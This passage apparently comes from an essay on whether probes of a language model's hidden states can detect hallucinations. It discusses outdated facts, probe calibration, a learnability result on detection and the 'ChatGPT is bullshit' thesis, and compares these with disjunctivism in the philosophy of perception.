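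The replay in the lemon thought experiment is routine in a network. Researchers can record the hidden states from one prompt and insert them into a run on another, as Kumaran and colleagues did at a single line break. If they replace the states of every token at one layer, the layers above compute the same next-token probabilities as in the original run, whatever the second prompt was about. Researchers can also change one part of a state and observe the effect on the answer. The corresponding experiment on the fusiform gyrus is still being planned.

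With these advantages, an observer no longer has to rely on self-report, partial recordings or unrepeatable events. The recorded numbers can still be hard to interpret, and the network may have discarded the relevant information by the layer under study, as happens in feature collapse. But a complete recording of every layer contains everything the network computed. If a properly trained detector still can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, the network may not have computed anything that distinguishes them.

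### When only the world changes

Suppose someone asks a model on Monday who the mayor of a town is, and it correctly answers "Anna Berg". Berg's successor takes office on Tuesday. On Wednesday someone runs the same model with the same prompt and random seed, and it gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

Write the complete set of hidden states as

h = F(θ, x, r),

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt and r for the random seed. A detector computes a score g(h). The election changes none of θ, x and r, so h is the same on both days, and so is g(h). A detector that accepts the answer on Monday will accept it on Wednesday, when it is false. One that rejects it on Wednesday would have rejected it on Monday, when it was true.

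If the example included a thousand mayors who had all lost office, the network would give a thousand right answers before they left and a thousand wrong ones afterward. The probe's scores for the two sets would be identical, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A better probe or more training examples would not change this, because the two sets differ only in facts outside the network.

People's beliefs can also become false without any change in their heads. A man who moved away last year may still believe that Berg is mayor after Berg leaves office on Tuesday. In its discussion of disjunctivism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that philosophers do not generally regard a belief's truth as one of its mental features.

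The mayor example has the same structure as the philosophers' matching hallucination, but it doesn't require an imaginary machine. The situation can arise whenever a fact changes after a model's training text was collected.

The argument does not depend on time either. Suppose that every published source gives a singer's birthday as 3 May. In one possible history the date is correct, and in another a clerk recorded it wrongly before anyone wrote about her. The training text could be the same in both, and so could the weights and hidden states. In that case, no one could tell from the hidden states which history is real. This is the extreme form of a problem Marks and Tegmark acknowledged, that they could not distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

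The hidden states change if the prompt changes. If the prompt contains today's date, a model may express doubt because its information is old, but the date does not reveal who won the election. If the prompt contains a news report about the new mayor, the states can reflect a conflict between the report and the name the model learned, but the new information comes from outside the model.

A detector can also learn which kinds of answers tend to go out of date. It might give lower scores to all answers about mayors than to answers about rivers, which would be sensible on average. But it couldn't tell which mayors had since left office unless they already differed in some way when the training text was written. For example, an elderly mayor near the end of a final term is a riskier answer than one just elected.

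The argument rules out a detector that reads only the internal state and is right in every possible situation. It does not apply to the many errors caused by a model having learned little about a subject, since that gap shows in the hidden states. Its practical importance depends on how many of a model's confident errors come from outdated information or were copied from mistaken sources.

### Calibration against outside facts

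Even when a network's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, researchers need labeled examples to learn which states go with which answers. People or programs produce these labels by comparing outputs with an outside record. The labels calibrate a probe much as the freezing and boiling points of water calibrate a thermometer. Without them, a researcher might find that answers fall into two groups but be unable to tell which group is right.

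The labels used to train a probe can also go out of date. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 answers about mayors a 95% chance of being right, and 95 of them are. Over the next few years, 19 of the 95 correctly named mayors leave office. Only 76 answers are now right, but the probe still gives all 100 a 95% chance. Researchers could retrain it on new labels, but the information about the changes would then come from the labels rather than from the network's internal state.

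In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study more generally what a detector must learn from. They treat the set of correct statements as an unknown "language" from a collection of candidates, and prove that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to identifying this language from examples. Because identification is a classical problem in learning theory that is known to be hard, the equivalence implies that detection is impossible for most collections if the detector learns only from correct statements. If it also learns from statements that experts have labelled as incorrect, detection becomes possible for every countable collection (one whose members can be put in a numbered list).

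A toy case shows why examples of errors matter. Let positive whole numbers stand for statements, and suppose that the set of correct ones is either {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, or all the numbers. A model outputs every number, and the detector has been given the numbers from 1 to 40 as correct examples. The model's output of 41 is a hallucination if the correct set stops at 40, but not if all numbers are correct. The 40 examples fit both possibilities, so seeing them again doesn't help.

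If the correct set stops at 40, the detector must eventually decide that the model hallucinates. But the next example might be 41, and the detector then faces the same problem with a set that stops at 41. If all the numbers are correct, a sequence of examples that waits long enough before introducing each new number will make the detector raise false alarms forever. One example that labels 41 as incorrect solves this problem because it rules out the set of all numbers.

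With labelled errors, the detector can use the first candidate on the numbered list that agrees with every example so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the correct one misclassifies some statement, and the detector drops it when that statement appears with its label. Since only finitely many candidates come before the correct one, the detector eventually reaches it and stays there.

Researchers train probes on both right and wrong answers, which fits the theorem. But the theorem only shows what is possible in principle. "Eventually" may mean after more examples than anyone could label, and the theorem doesn't establish which hidden states to read or whether a linear probe would be enough. It also assumes that the correct set stays fixed while the detector learns, so it offers no guarantee about facts that change.

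### Whether true and false outputs come from one process

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, defend something like a common kind claim for language models. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a language model produces likely text in the same way whether the text turns out to be true or false. They therefore object to "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They also reject "confabulation", because it implies that something different happens when the output is false.

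No separate mechanism switches on whenever a model makes an error. The same layers with the same weights compute every answer. If the internal activity behind true and false answers were therefore always alike, looking for a difference would be pointless.

But "the same process" can mean the aim of training, the trained network, or the computation the network runs on a particular prompt. Two computations can differ even when they share an aim and a network. A spreadsheet may apply one formula to every loan application, yet the intermediate figures for a safe loan and a risky one differ, and an auditor can see that difference.

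Cheang and colleagues found that language models' internal states differ between correct answers and most wrong ones, and Ferrando and colleagues found that they differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model only to predict text, and it learned to separate true from false statements. Later training may also reward other things, such as correct answers or admissions of ignorance.

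The one-process view better fits associated hallucinations, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, which Cheang and colleagues had trouble distinguishing from correct answers with their detectors. The view is exactly right in the mayor example, where the true and false answers come from numerically identical computations. Whether a network's internal state distinguishes a false output from a correct one therefore depends on how the error arose.

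Hicks and colleagues' main claim is that language models have no concern for truth. Detecting an internal difference between right and wrong answers doesn't refute this, because a probe could separate them by detecting unfamiliar names in a model that had no such concern. Their claim also doesn't show that a monitor must fail, since people can learn the wind's direction from a weather vane, which has no concern for truth either.

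### Where the comparison with perception ends

The imagery experiments concern where a signal comes from, whereas error detection in a language model concerns whether an answer is true. In Dijkstra and Fleming's matching condition, people imagined a pattern while the same pattern was on the screen, so what a person imagines can match what is there. Similarly, a model can guess a birthday correctly without having learned it, or use something it has learned and still be wrong. The closest counterpart in a language model to a brain signal that marks imagery is probably a feature that marks an unfamiliar name. Both carry information about where an output comes from, but they are only indirect evidence about whether it is right.

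The disjunctivist's positive account of perception has no obvious counterpart in a model that answers from memory. Naive realists can say that seeing a lemon differs from hallucinating one because the lemon itself is part of the experience of seeing it. When a model names the mayor, the mayor is not present to it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its false answers are closer to a person's outdated or mistaken beliefs than to hallucinations. A model that receives live images would be a better comparison, although a replayed recording could give it exactly the same input as the real scene.

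Disjunctivists and their opponents disagree about the nature of perceptions and hallucinations, which are conscious experiences, whereas a network's output is a piece of text or a class label. If a correct output and a confident error came from identical hidden states, this would not support the common kind claim, that perceptions and hallucinations are the same kind of experience. A probe that separates correct outputs from confident errors would not support disjunctivism either.
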